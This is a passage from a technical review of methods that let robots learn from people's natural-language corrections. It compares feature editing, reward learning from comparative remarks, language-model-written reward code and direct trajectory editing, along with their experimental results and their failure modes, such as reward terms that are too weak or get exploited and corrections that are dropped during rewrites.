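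This split makes sense because GPT-4o can predict fairly well what people care about around a laptop but can't determine how much this person cares. Peng and colleagues compared ALGAE with a version in which the model proposed both the features and the weights, scoring the resulting motions from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When a simulated arm had to carry coffee to a new goal without passing over a laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90 and the model alone scored 0.63. When the arm had to keep the coffee away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the model alone scored 0.67. The model's own rewards tended to include many irrelevant features. In tests on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, they included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene.

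ALGAE's stopping rule measured the remaining difference in the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't have access to. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge when to stop instead. They also note that the method works only where the language model's priors match what the user wants. ALGAE can only add features, so a mistaken feature stays on the list.

### Three kinds of edit in FLEX

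FLEX, the October 2026 system, was built partly to fix that. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes three faults in a feature set. The set may lack a relevant feature, contain an irrelevant one, or define a feature too narrowly. FLEX has an operation for each, ADD, MASK and GENERALIZE respectively, and GPT-4o carries out all three.

Suppose a robot in a simulated kitchen has features for its distance to the goal and to the fridge, and somebody says "Don't burn yourself on the stove." ADD checks whether the existing features already account for the sentence. If they don't, GPT-4o proposes one new feature, in this case distance to the stove, and a further query produces its code. GENERALIZE prompts GPT-4o to state the intent behind the sentence in at most two sentences, then checks whether that intent applies to each feature. It might broaden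 "distance to the stove" to "distance to heat sources", which also covers the kettle. MASK checks each feature separately and removes distance to the fridge. Querying one feature at a time gave more consistent answers than asking for the whole list.

The operations run in the order ADD, GENERALIZE, MASK. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, the stove feature wouldn't be broadened, and the robot might still brush past the kettle. MASK runs last so that it evaluates the relevance of features in their final form. For example, when a correction mentions a phone, a feature for distance to the laptop could seem irrelevant, but one for distance to electronics wouldn't. Other orders need another pass to reach a consistent result.

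As in ALGAE, demonstrations then set the weights, so FLEX needs examples of good trajectories as well as the owner's sentence. Removing a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, which the learning step could find by itself with plenty of demonstrations. Removal is useful when there are only a few, because a path that avoids the stove may also happen to stay near the fridge, and the learner can't tell which of the two the person cared about. Reweighting the existing features can't substitute for ADD, even with plenty of demonstrations.

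FLEX's published prompts would probably mishandle the vase sentence. They specify a feature that code can compute from the robot's position relative to objects, and their worked examples cover distance and orientation. The likely result is "distance to the vase", which makes the arm take a wider path without slowing down. The trajectory data are enough to calculate speed, so a different prompt might well fix this.

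The example code for the arm is also weakened by averaging the penalty over all matching objects. If the weight stays the same after the feature has grown from "laptop" to "electronics", a laptop on a desk with four other devices counts only a fifth as much as it would alone. The robot would therefore be less careful about each device as more were added to the desk.

### Testing the operations separately and in sequence

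The researchers built seven navigation scenarios on a 9-by-9 grid, one for each combination of the three operations. They made a kitchen version, with a stove and a kettle to avoid, and a terrain version, with lava and a swamp. They compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. One, Mask-From-Exhaustive, starts with every feature the model can list and removes the irrelevant ones. The other asks GPT-4o for a complete new list in a single query. Scores again run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

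| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Mask-From-Exhaustive | Single query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE and Mask-From-Exhaustive lack some of the operations, so their low scores are expected. The single-query method could make any edit, but it scored only 0.64 on adding one feature, compared with 0.99 on a combined edit. Dividing the job into small questions clearly helped GPT-4o. A 2026 model might need this help less, but nobody has reported that comparison.

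The paper also leaves unclear whether ALGAE received the person's correction. It describes ALGAE as using the correction, but says that ALGAE's prompts follow the 2024 original exactly, and those prompts have no place for a correction.

When the operations were tested individually over 105 trials, ADD produced the wrong result in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit, as would about 60% of five-correction runs. The scores in the table are much better than these error rates suggest, so probably many wrong edits are harmless or the demonstrations compensate for them.

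Corrections accumulate in real use, so the researchers also tested sequences of five on a simulated Franka arm. In the coffee version, the person cares about keeping coffee away from electronics:

1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person mistakenly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl", and ADD creates a feature for it.
2. A laptop appears. "Don't spill on my laptop" adds a laptop feature.
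3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so one feature pulls the arm in while the other pushes it away. The person says to ignore the bowl, and MASK removes it.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The arm avoids both, and the person is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone. The arm ignores the phone until a further correction broadens the laptop feature to all electronics.

Stage 4 is the most worrying because the robot moves correctly even though its cost is wrong, so a person watching can't see the error. The robot can pass any number of demonstrations in the owner's living room and then fail when someone tidies the desk. An engineer could catch the error by reading the feature list, which is an advantage of keeping features as named pieces of code.

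FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its scores high across all five stages. The other methods got worse as they accumulated spurious features or overfitted to the latest scene. The averages also include similar sequences with a lit candle and a bowling ball. The sequences were designed to make every operation necessary at some point, so the results show that add-only editing can fail badly, but not how often it would fail in an ordinary home.

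Twelve people then typed their own corrections, five for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding of intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than Mask-From-Exhaustive only on understanding of intent. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly between FLEX and either method. The study didn't include the single-query method. Participants watched a simulated arm because some competing methods produced erratic motions. The experimenters told them which preference to teach. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka, and FLEX again learned the right reward by the end of the sequence.

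*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX uses language only to decide which features count, not how much each one counts. This limits everyday corrections. Suppose the cost already includes a feature for the laptop and the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop". The weight stays the same because the ADD operation finds that the feature exists, the other operations probably leave it alone, and the weights are learned from the same demonstrations. The arm then repeats the motion the owner complained about, and the owner has to demonstrate a wider path to change it.

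### How far a correction should reach

Broadening a feature from "laptop" to "electronics" requires a guess about the speaker's reasons. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, make the same kind of guess without changing the features or the weights. GIFT gives GPT-4o some demonstrations and some less suitable trajectories from the same scenes, and asks for the intent that separates them. When a new object appears, the model decides which familiar object plays the same role under that intent:

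reward(new trajectory) = learned reward(the trajectory with new objects replaced by familiar ones)

For example, if a person has shown the robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, GIFT treats modelling clay like the paintbrush and packs it. Matching by appearance would favour a scrubbing brush, and matching by name would favour a toothbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on more than 50 objects that the robot hadn't trained on, measuring how often the reward picked the trajectory that the simulated person preferred. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill. It also favoured the right objects on a real Franka. One practical difference is that FLEX writes the broader category into the cost once, where someone can inspect it, whereas GIFT queries the model again about each new scene.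 GIFT's cost therefore stays stable, but the robot's treatment of a new object depends on a new judgment by the model.

Amin and colleagues warn that the model may infer intents that are too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT doesn't abstain when it is uncertain. "Slow down near the vase" could apply only to this vase, because it is an heirloom, or to anything breakable. If the model reads it too narrowly, the owner will have to make the same complaint about a different object. An overly broad reading is easier to miss, because the robot slows down around every glass in the kitchen and the owner may blame its hardware.

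Common sense doesn't always predict what a user wants. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) concerns features whose importance depends on the situation, such as distance to a stove that may be on or off. Of 12 participants who described their preferences, 7 shared a general preference about the stove and the other 5 each had their own variation. For example, once the stove was off, one user didn't mind where the robot went, while another still didn't want it to pass directly above. A language model that guessed the majority preference would have been wrong about the other 5. FLEX has the same weakness with personal or counterintuitive preferences.

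### Learning weights from "move slower"

Some systems instead use remarks to learn how much each feature matters. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences that compare the motion just shown with a better one, such as "move slower" or "move farther from the stove". The robot shows one trajectory, the person says how to improve it, and the robot updates its estimate of the person's reward.

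The system first has to learn what the sentences mean as changes in motion. Its training data are pairs of trajectories, A and B, with a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence needn't express anyone's preference. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a T5 language model turns the sentence into another list, ψ. Training makes the sentence line up with the difference between the trajectories, by maximising

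sigmoid(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A sentence is represented as a direction, ψ. If the robot shows a trajectory described by the numbers φ and the person says "move slower", φ + ψ represents the improved trajectory, even if no robot has ever performed it.

The reward r comes from a standard model of choice known as Bradley–Terry:

P(improved preferred to shown) = exp r(φ + ψ) / [exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)]

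The person talked about speed when they could have mentioned the stove, so slowing down would probably improve the trajectory more than moving away from the stove. The system therefore also learns that r(φ + ψ) should be higher than r(φ + ψ′), where ψ′ comes from a sentence the person didn't use.

If we assume that r is a weighted sum, r(φ) = θ · φ, the two probabilities simplify to sigmoid(θ · ψ) and sigmoid(θ · (ψ − ψ′)). Suppose "slower" and "farther from the stove" are separate directions of length 1, with weights of 1 and 0.2. The model gives a probability of 0.73 that the slower trajectory is better than the one shown, and 0.69 that it is better than the one farther from the stove. Updating on the correction "slower" increases both probabilities by raising the weight on slowness and lowering the weight on distance.

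In this simplified version, φ cancels out, so "slower" counts the same whether the arm was moving fast or already moving slowly. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, which can treat the two cases differently.

On held-out data from two simulated tasks, the direction inferred from the sentence was correct 84.9% and 82.9% of the time, so roughly one in six was backwards. Leaving T5 frozen reduced accuracy to 76% and 73%. GPT-3.5 was used only to reword the training sentences.

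Ten people then taught a real WidowX arm to take a spoon from a wall while avoiding a pan on the stove. They did this both with comparative sentences and by the more common method of watching two trajectories and picking one, which conveys at most one bit of information per answer. With sentences, ratings were 23.9% higher on average and each query took 11.3% less time, including typing. Nine of the ten people found language satisfactory for time efficiency, and one found picking satisfactory. Eight found picking satisfactory for convenience, and six said the same of language. The robot could only choose among 32 recorded trajectories, not plan new ones.

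Yang and colleagues also tried using each sentence to find a better trajectory without learning a reward. The motions improved, but the robot could get stuck cycling among several decent ones because it discarded each remark after acting on it. For example, if a user said "slower" and then "farther from the stove," the robot might return to its old speed. Learning a reward avoids this by using the whole history of remarks.

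Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, added a way of choosing which trajectory to show next. The robot picks the one with the greatest expected information gain:

gain = H(remark | trajectory) − E[H(remark | trajectory, weights)]

Here H measures uncertainty about what the person will say. The gain is high when the robot can't predict the person's remark but could if it knew their preferences. People's ratings averaged 8.31% higher when trajectories were chosen for this gain than when they were chosen at random. This method suits a setup session, in which the owner has agreed to watch a few test runs. During a real task, such as carrying someone's coffee, the robot shouldn't choose its route to learn from the person's corrections.

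The vase sentence would be difficult here too, because each training sentence in these experiments described a change in one property, such as speed or distance to an object, and the system can handle only objects that appeared in its training data. It would probably treat "Slow down near the vase" much like "move slower" and slow the whole trip. Abi Nader and colleagues' QuickLAP also learns weights, but from words and a physical correction together.

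### Judging learned weights by the motion they produce

Comparing the weights of a system like this with the user's true ones in simulation can be a misleading test, because different weights can produce the same behavior. In the vase calculation, multiplying both 0.25 and w by ten leaves every speed unchanged. Differences other than scaling can be harmless too, and *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that inaccurate weights may still lead to the optimal solution.

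Testing predictions can mislead in the other direction. In simulations by Hirota and colleagues, learning from pairs of trajectories predicted the simulated person's preferences increasingly well on average, while the trajectory it ranked highest got worse. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviewed the usual measures of learned rewards and found that both main classes can fail to show how good the robot's behaviour will be. So an update needs a test on planned motions in several arrangements of the room. The fourth stage of the coffee sequence would have passed this test in the original arrangement but failed once somebody moved the laptop.

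The owner's next remark is often the best clue to what went wrong. If the owner says "Not that slow over there" after the system changes a weight, that suggests the cost needs a feature for location. If the owner repeats the same complaint word for word, that suggests the system recognised the feature but did not change its weight. If the owner starts correcting things that used to be fine, an engineer should look for a spurious feature or one that has become too general.

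## Having a language model rewrite the reward code

A language model can write the whole reward program, including the weights, rather than adding one feature at a time as FLEX does. It can respond to "Stay even further away from the laptop", which FLEX can't act on by itself, by increasing a number in the code, so the owner doesn't have to demonstrate anything. However, as with *VoxPoser*, the model has to choose numbers nobody has given it.

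### From a remark to an edited program

The language model's prompt contains a description of the functions available in the robot's controller, the current reward program, the conversation so far, and the person's new remark. The model returns a new reward program. An optimiser, usually the planner, searches for a motion that scores well under that program. The robot carries out the motion, on hardware or in simulation, and the person watches and speaks again.

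The invented program below moves a cup along the sideboard to a tray. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The score accumulates every second until the cup arrives.

```
# Before
def reward(s):
    return -5 * distance(s.cup, s.tray)

# After "slow down near the vase"
def reward(s):
    score = -5 * distance(s.cup, s.tray)
    if distance(s.gripper, s.vase) < 0.3:
        score -= 60 * max(0, s.gripper_speed - 0.1)
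    return score
```

The new lines subtract points whenever the gripper moves faster than 10 centimetres per second within 30 centimetres of the vase. The owner didn't specify the 0.3, the 0.1 or the penalty weight of 60, and the weight is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the arm's top speed is 0.5 m/s, it has no room to go round the vase, and the half-metre of path near the vase is about 1 metre from the tray. At 0.1 m/s, the arm spends 5 seconds there and loses 25 points for being away from the tray. At top speed, it spends 1 second there and loses 29 points, 5 for distance and 24 for speed. The slow pass loses 4 fewer points, so the arm slows down.

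With a weight of 20, the fast pass would lose only 13 points and the arm would still race past the vase, even though the code has no bug and looks like a correct response to the remark. A weight of 60 also stops working if somebody moves the tray half a metre further away, because the slow pass then loses 37.5 points and the fast one 31.5.

### Describing the motion before coding it

In 2023, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn a person's words into reward code in two steps. The first prompt has GPT-4 describe the motion by filling in a template, with blanks for details such as the torso's height and the direction it faces. The second prompt has it turn that description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions. When the researchers skipped the first step and asked the robot to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but no reward for moving the hand to the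 handle. The template makes this mistake less likely because its first line has a blank for the object the palm should approach.

The system was tested on 17 simulated tasks. Nine were for a four-legged robot, such as rolling over or standing on its hind legs, and eight were for an arm with a dexterous hand, such as flipping an object or turning on a tap. GPT-4 wrote ten programs per task, and the planner ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks. Code as Policies, in which the language model calls ready-made skills such as "walk" or "close the hand", solved 50%. Code as Policies did well on tasks that fitted its skills, such as touching an object. But each robot had only about three movement skills, so more skills would probably have narrowed the gap.

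The comparison provides less evidence about corrections, since only two of the 17 tasks included a follow-up remark (one was "Lift it even higher", about a paw). Yu and colleagues separately demonstrated longer exchanges, including one in which the four-legged robot learned to moonwalk on its hind legs from one instruction and three further remarks. At first its feet swung the wrong way. The user explained what a moonwalk was and asked for a speed of 0.5 m/s. GPT-4 raised the backward speed from 0.2 to 0.5, reversed the swing of both hind feet, and kept the upright posture. This is how a correction should work, but it is a single selected example.

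The system also ran on a real arm, which pushed and grasped objects, but the paper gives no success rates for it. The system's reward functions could not vary over time, and none of the functions for the arm and hand measured speed near an object, so a programmer would have had to write a new one to handle "Slow down near the vase."

### Training the model on past corrections

Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, tested corrections much more directly. They recruited 35 people with no robotics or programming role to teach 78 tasks to five robots: a robot dog, a mobile robot with one arm, two different two-armed robots, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The teachers typed messages beside a simulation of the robot, and a language model, PaLM 2-S, replied with reward code. A session failed if the robot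 hadn't done the task after seven messages. A typical turn took 56 seconds; the teacher spent most of that time watching the robot, and the model took two or three seconds to generate the code.

The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on 299 successful sessions. One version, LMPC-Rollouts, learned to predict the rest of a conversation, including the person's messages and the code. When a new message arrives, it generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that succeeds in the fewest turns, and sends the robot only the first program from it. It repeats this after the next message, much as model predictive control replans after every step. A simpler version, LMPC-Skip, learned to predict only the final program. The researchers also tried adding similar past examples to PaLM 2-S's prompt without fine-tuning it.

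On the 27 tasks that were not in the training data, the results were as follows. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Solved by the first message | Solved after further messages | Total | Share of first-message failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% | 27% |
| PaLM 2-S with retrieved examples | 27.9% | 24.0% | 51.9% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% | 31% |
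| LMPC-Rollouts | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 48% |

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement from 39.4% to 66.3% came from better responses to the first message, which is an instruction rather than a correction. But LMPC-Rollouts also got much better at recovering from a failed first attempt, while LMPC-Skip barely improved at this. LMPC-Skip solved more tasks on the first attempt, so its remaining tasks may have been harder. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first message and LMPC-Rollouts for later ones.

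They also report that the average number of corrections in successful sessions fell from 2.4 to 1.9. This count includes the original instruction, so the number of actual corrections fell from about 1.4 to 0.9. But the teachers rated only 18.1% of the original model's replies after the first message as good, and 26.5% of those from LMPC-Rollouts, the best model.

Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 53.8% to 75% on eight tasks with a real robot dog and a real mobile arm, with four or five trials per task. Successful sessions took 2.9 messages on average both before and after fine-tuning. A second round of fine-tuning, on sessions with the improved models, brought no further gain.

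Part of the benefit came from imitating good teachers. The researchers labelled the sessions of the most successful quarter of users during training, then told the model to treat every user as one of them. Without this label, success on new tasks fell by 10.5 percentage points. The best teachers also used exact numbers less often than other users. This is a little surprising because the system writes numbers into code, and Liang and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

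### Replanning and retraining

A planner can use a new reward program in its next search. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error under a given reward) has parameters shaped by the old reward, so it has to train again before the owner sees any difference.

Two well-known systems from 2023, *Eureka* and *Text2Reward*, work in this slower way, and both use GPT-4. *Eureka* generates several reward programs at once, trains a policy on each, and scores the policies with a fixed measure of success. It then adds a written summary of the best result to the prompt for the next round, and a person's comment can be added there too. *Text2Reward* generates rewards that give credit for partial progress, then revises them in response to human comments. Before any such revision, policies trained with its code performed about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better,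 on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

Srivastava, Wang and colleagues point out in *ROSETTA* that both systems need people to write several rounds of comments specifically to help the robot reach a fixed goal. This suits an engineer developing a skill over an afternoon, but not an owner who needs the robot to avoid a nearby vase immediately.

One advantage of retraining is that the resulting policy can run on the robot's own computer, while Liang and colleagues needed machines with 128 processor cores to plan motions at an interactive speed. As a compromise, they trained one policy for their robot dog that takes the reward's weights and targets as an input. A new program then changes the dog's behaviour without further training, provided the new reward resembles those used in training. The reward for hopping while turning did not resemble them. The task worked in every simulated trial with the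 planner, but the real dog often tripped after a few hops and succeeded in only 25% of trials.

Newer work also tries to avoid retraining after every revision. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CARD (2025) does this by revising reward code using feedback from trajectories. PROF (2025) extends the approach to offline learning, where the robot has only recorded data. These methods reduce the work each revision takes, but the survey doesn't describe either as a way of handling an owner's remarks.

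### Handling remarks that change the goal

Srivastava and colleagues designed *ROSETTA* for people who change their minds. They presented it at a workshop in 2025 and then at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o looks at images of the robot's last attempt and the person's earlier remarks, then rewrites the new remark as a complete instruction. For example, one person asked for the robot to start further back and then said "no, get it to the center". GPT-4o's version specified that the ball should go to the centre of the target and that the robot should still start further back. GPT-4o then breaks the task into stages, and a second model, o1-mini, writes the reward code. The system checks the code against a list of common reward-design mistakes, producing several variants. It trains policies on up to three variants, and the person chooses the best from videos.

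The evaluation covered 116 remarks, given in sequences of two to four, in five simulated environments. People were more satisfied after 86% of the remarks, and the trained policies had an average success rate of 87%. These are strong results for comments as loose as "go slower, that's stressful to watch". They depend partly on letting people choose among three videos of new behaviours, since a household robot would normally show its owner only one. A real arm stacking cubes had an average success rate of 72.5% after the first remark and 80% after the second, over four short sequences.

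*ROSETTA* clearly beat *Eureka* and *Text2Reward* when a remark added or changed a requirement, but the three systems performed about the same when a remark only pointed out that the robot had failed at the existing task. "Slow down near the vase" adds a requirement, so *ROSETTA* should help there. The test allowed each system only one round per remark, which put the two older systems at a disadvantage because they depend on several.

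Rewriting reward code is a good choice when people's remarks are too varied for a fixed list of features, the program can read the quantities they mention, and a planner can act on the edit immediately. It is excessive for a single adjustment to an otherwise good path, because writing code to edit the waypoints leaves less room for error. A change to the order of steps usually belongs in the code that calls the robot's skills.

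### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

Generated code that crashes is the easy case, because *ROSETTA* can return the error message to the model and ask for a repair. In Liang and colleagues' study, 17.4% of sessions with the original PaLM 2-S involved invalid code, and fine-tuning reduced this to 7.8%. The share involving code that ignored the person's feedback fell less, from 16.8% to 11.3%.

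A program can also run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a generated reward for simulated locomotion that penalised walking faster than 1 m/s and standing taller than 1.2 m. Neither was a mistake in the task, and the program in effect rewarded staying put. The paper corrects the generated reward by adding a second one, learned from preferences. The correction worked slowly in this case because the second reward first had to cancel out part of the bad one.

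*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) observes that a reward can be precise as a program and still miss what the person meant. This can happen when the interface lacks a variable the reward needs. For example, if the robot's software doesn't report whether the cup is full, rewriting the code can't make the arm careful only with full cups until a programmer adds that measurement.

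A high success rate with an unhappy user is the sign of this kind of failure. Srivastava and colleagues often saw it when somebody phrased a remark unusually. The model returned the previous program almost unchanged, so the robot kept succeeding at the old task. Restating the remark first helped. They also found that the policy people chose had the highest success rate only 66% of the time, so automatically selecting the top scorer would often have given people a policy they didn't want.

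### One term that swamps the rest

In one *ROSETTA* trial, a person wanted the robot to push a ball along the table instead of picking it up. The new reward included a penalty for opening the gripper, but the bonus for getting the ball to its target was larger, so the most successful policies still picked the ball up. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently and never reached the target. The vase program with a weight of 20 fails in the same way, because the term added to the code is too small to change how the robot moves.

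Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the default weights themselves, so that all the terms had about the same magnitude. GPT-4 could change a term's target or switch the term off without having to invent a weight. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the freedom that made reward code attractive, and the targets can be arbitrary too. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) reports that when the model was prompted to explain its torso height of 0.3 metres for the moonwalk, its explanation was that the value was arbitrary and needed adjusting to the robot. Srivastava and colleagues report no remedy for the ball-pushing failure.

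### Corrections that disappear in a rewrite

Because the model usually returns a complete program, it can leave out a line it added after an earlier remark. In the published code of Yu and colleagues, a user tells the robot to put an apple in a drawer "while keep it open", and the program includes a term for the open drawer. The user then asks the robot to release the apple and move its hand away. The new program resets the reward and contains only a term for the hand, so nothing in it keeps the drawer open. This omission was harmless because nothing was likely to close the drawer, but if the program had lost the speed limit near the vase, the robot could have moved too fast there on its next trip.

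Long conversations make this more likely. Liang and colleagues note that a model can lose earlier instructions once they no longer fit in its context, the amount of text it can process at once. Models in 2026 can process far longer conversations, but a model can still omit a line that is in its context. *ROSETTA* repeats old requirements in its restated remarks, which helps, but none of these papers reports an automatic check that every earlier correction has been kept. Comparing the old and new programs line by line would be an easy first step.

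Giving the model the old program also has a drawback, because mistakes carry over along with good lines. In another *ROSETTA* sequence, the code placed the target for grasping an apple 10 centimetres too high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. After the next remark, the model copied the error into the new program. The robot kept reaching for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough, and its success rate was zero. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a key failure of including the previous reward in the prompt and offer no fix.

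### Motions that exploit a loose term

An optimiser picks the motion that scores best, even if the person never imagined it. If the arm in the vase example has room to go round, it won't slow down. A path that used to pass 15 centimetres from the vase can skirt the 30-centimetre circle at full speed, with about 4 centimetres of extra travel. The detour loses roughly 5 points, compared with 25 for passing slowly. Some owners would be satisfied with the detour, but one whose laptop is on the other side of the path would not.

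Yu and colleagues ran into a physical version of this problem when their planner found fast, dexterous manoeuvres that worked in simulation but that real hardware couldn't perform. They added a term that penalises quick movements, including any gripper speed above 0.3 m/s, and encourages the gripper to open and close at sensible moments. The term restrains motion in general, so it won't stop the planner from exploiting a loophole that involves only slow movements.

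Rewards based only on the present moment can also be exploited. Srivastava and colleagues told participants not to ask for things like "pause your gripper 2cm above the sphere, then continue down", because the program had no record of whether the pause had already happened. The most successful policies paused above the sphere and stayed there. Liang and colleagues partly address this with a code format that lets the model write several rewards in sequence, with a condition for moving from one to the next. For other loosely specified reward terms, these systems rely entirely on the person to notice the odd motion and say something.

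## Editing a planned trajectory directly

When a program edits the planned waypoints directly, no planner searches for a new motion, so none can exploit a loosely written reward. The method works with any planner that outputs waypoints, and with paths recorded by guiding the arm by hand, which may have no cost function. The owner can compare the old and new paths on a screen before the arm moves. A well-made edit leaves the rest of the motion unchanged, whereas a new cost weight can change any part of it.

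However, the edit is lost when the planner searches for a new path, for example because somebody has put a bowl in the way. Reapplying the edit to each new path would preserve it, but only if the edit refers to the vase rather than to specific waypoints, such as 12 to 18. Path editing is therefore best for a motion that is nearly right and that the robot will perform once or replay from a recording.

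### Learning edits from examples

*LATTE* (Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a neural network trained to turn an old trajectory and a sentence into a new trajectory. It uses two pretrained models with frozen parameters. BERT, a language model, encodes the sentence, and CLIP compares the sentence with a picture of each object to find the one it mentions. A transformer combines their outputs with the objects' positions and 40 waypoints from the old path, then outputs the new path one waypoint at a time.

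A program generated all 100,000 training examples. It drew a random smooth path, scattered objects around it and picked a sentence about direction, speed or distance to an object. A hand-written formula then turned the sentence into a field of forces that pushed the path into its new shape. As with Sharma and colleagues' cost maps, the network learned to imitate rules that people had written. But the examples included sentences like "go slower when next to x", so the vase sentence fits LaTTe better than it fits most of the systems described so far.

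The network's output may run through an obstacle. To prevent this, the system moves each waypoint in small steps from its old position towards its new one and stops it at the edge of any forbidden region. This keeps the waypoints safe if the old path was safe, but neighbouring waypoints can stop at different points and leave a kink in the path.

Ten people typed their own corrections, 48% of which contained words that weren't in the network's training data. The users judged the new path better in 46% of cases, the same in 30% and worse in 24%. With vocabulary from the training set, the figures were 66%, 26% and 8%. Bucker and colleagues count only the "worse" cases as failures, which is generous, since someone who asks for a change and sees none will probably have to ask again. Although the earlier version in *Reshaping Robot Trajectories Using Natural Language Commands* (2022) was limited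 to two dimensions, people significantly preferred language to guiding the arm by hand or programming a cost function.

### Matching the remark to a prepared edit

*ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) separates interpreting a correction from changing the trajectory. It has eight kinds of edit: moving closer to an object, moving further from it, and shifting in each of six directions. Each kind has a list of typical phrases, such as "Stay away from {obj}", and the system replaces {obj} with the names of the objects it detects.

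A small language model turns the person's remark and every stored phrase into lists of numbers called embeddings. The program picks the phrase whose embedding points in the direction most similar to the remark's. If the similarity is below 0.6, it can alert the user instead of guessing. Otherwise it applies the matching edit:

new waypoint = old waypoint + w × force

When an edit refers to an object, the force acts only on waypoints within a radius of 0.3, along the line between each waypoint and the object. When an edit shifts the path, the force acts on all of it. The researchers set w to 1.0, so "a bit closer" and "much closer" have the same effect. An optimiser then makes sure the arm can physically follow the result.

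The journal version of *ExTraCT* (2024) compares its system with LaTTe on 65,261 examples from LaTTe's own dataset. It reports that LaTTe moved the path the right way in only 54.5% of corrections about distance to an object, which is close to chance. The two systems performed about equally well on simple shifts.

To find out why, the researchers searched the dataset for the sentences most similar to "stay further away from the Egyptian cat". One of the closest was "stay closer to the Egyptian cat". The sentences share most of their words, so their embeddings are similar although their meanings are opposite. The word vectors in Park and colleagues' parser could cause the same confusion.

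This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The researchers measured similarity with a different embedding model from the one LaTTe uses. LaTTe also failed when they kept the sentence the same but moved the object or changed the initial path, which sentence embeddings can't explain. The path bent the wrong way, with nothing to indicate which part of the network was responsible.

ExTraCT makes the same kind of mistake, but an engineer can see it happen. For example, it matched "Drive a lot closer to the meat market" to the stored phrase "Stay a lot further away from meat market". In a simulated study, 15 people gave or judged 225 corrections, and ExTraCT got 27 (12%) wrong. Of these, 12 needed an edit that wasn't on its list, 10 contained two requests at once, and 5 were wrong matches. Adding the mismatched phrases to the stored phrases removed the matching errors, but the retest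 used the same corrections, so the new phrases were bound to match.

The standard list has no edit for speed. The closest phrase to "slow down near the vase" might well be "Stay close to vase", and if the similarity reached 0.6, the arm would move towards the vase at full speed. A programmer can add speed edits, and the researchers added edits for speed and bite size for a feeding robot.

### Code that edits waypoints

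OVITA, a system by Maurya and colleagues, replaces the list of edits with a program written for each remark. The language model's prompt describes the coordinate system, the scene and two functions, one that returns the trajectory and one that returns the objects' positions and sizes. The model writes a short plan in words, and Python code to carry it out. The code can handle exact distances ("Go left by 0.2") and add waypoints, for example to put a spiral in the middle of a path. The model is also less likely to confuse "closer" with "further", because it doesn't have to choose the most similar stored phrase and the direction of the change is visible in the code.

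The code can still contain a bad choice. In a published example, the instruction is to move closer to a cassette at a constant speed. The program moves every waypoint 10% of the way towards the cassette, so the distant parts of the path move most, including the start and the destination. An arm meant to put something down a metre from the cassette would miss by 10 centimetres.

After the code has run, an optional step repairs the path with a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers handle these problems quickly. The objective is to minimise

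λ_dev · ‖x − x_ref‖² + λ_smooth · ‖Dx‖²

Here x lists the position and speed of every waypoint, x_ref is the path as the code left it, and Dx lists the differences between neighbouring waypoints. The first term keeps the path close to the requested edit and the second smooths it. The constraints are:

- **Workspace:** a drone or ground robot must stay inside a box, at least a margin δ from each side. An arm must stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from a fixed centre.
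- **Obstacles:** ‖p − o‖² ≥ R² + δ², where p is a waypoint's position and the obstacle is a sphere with centre o and radius R.
- **Speed:** v ≤ v_max at every waypoint.
- **Ends (optional):** the first and last waypoints must equal those in x_ref.

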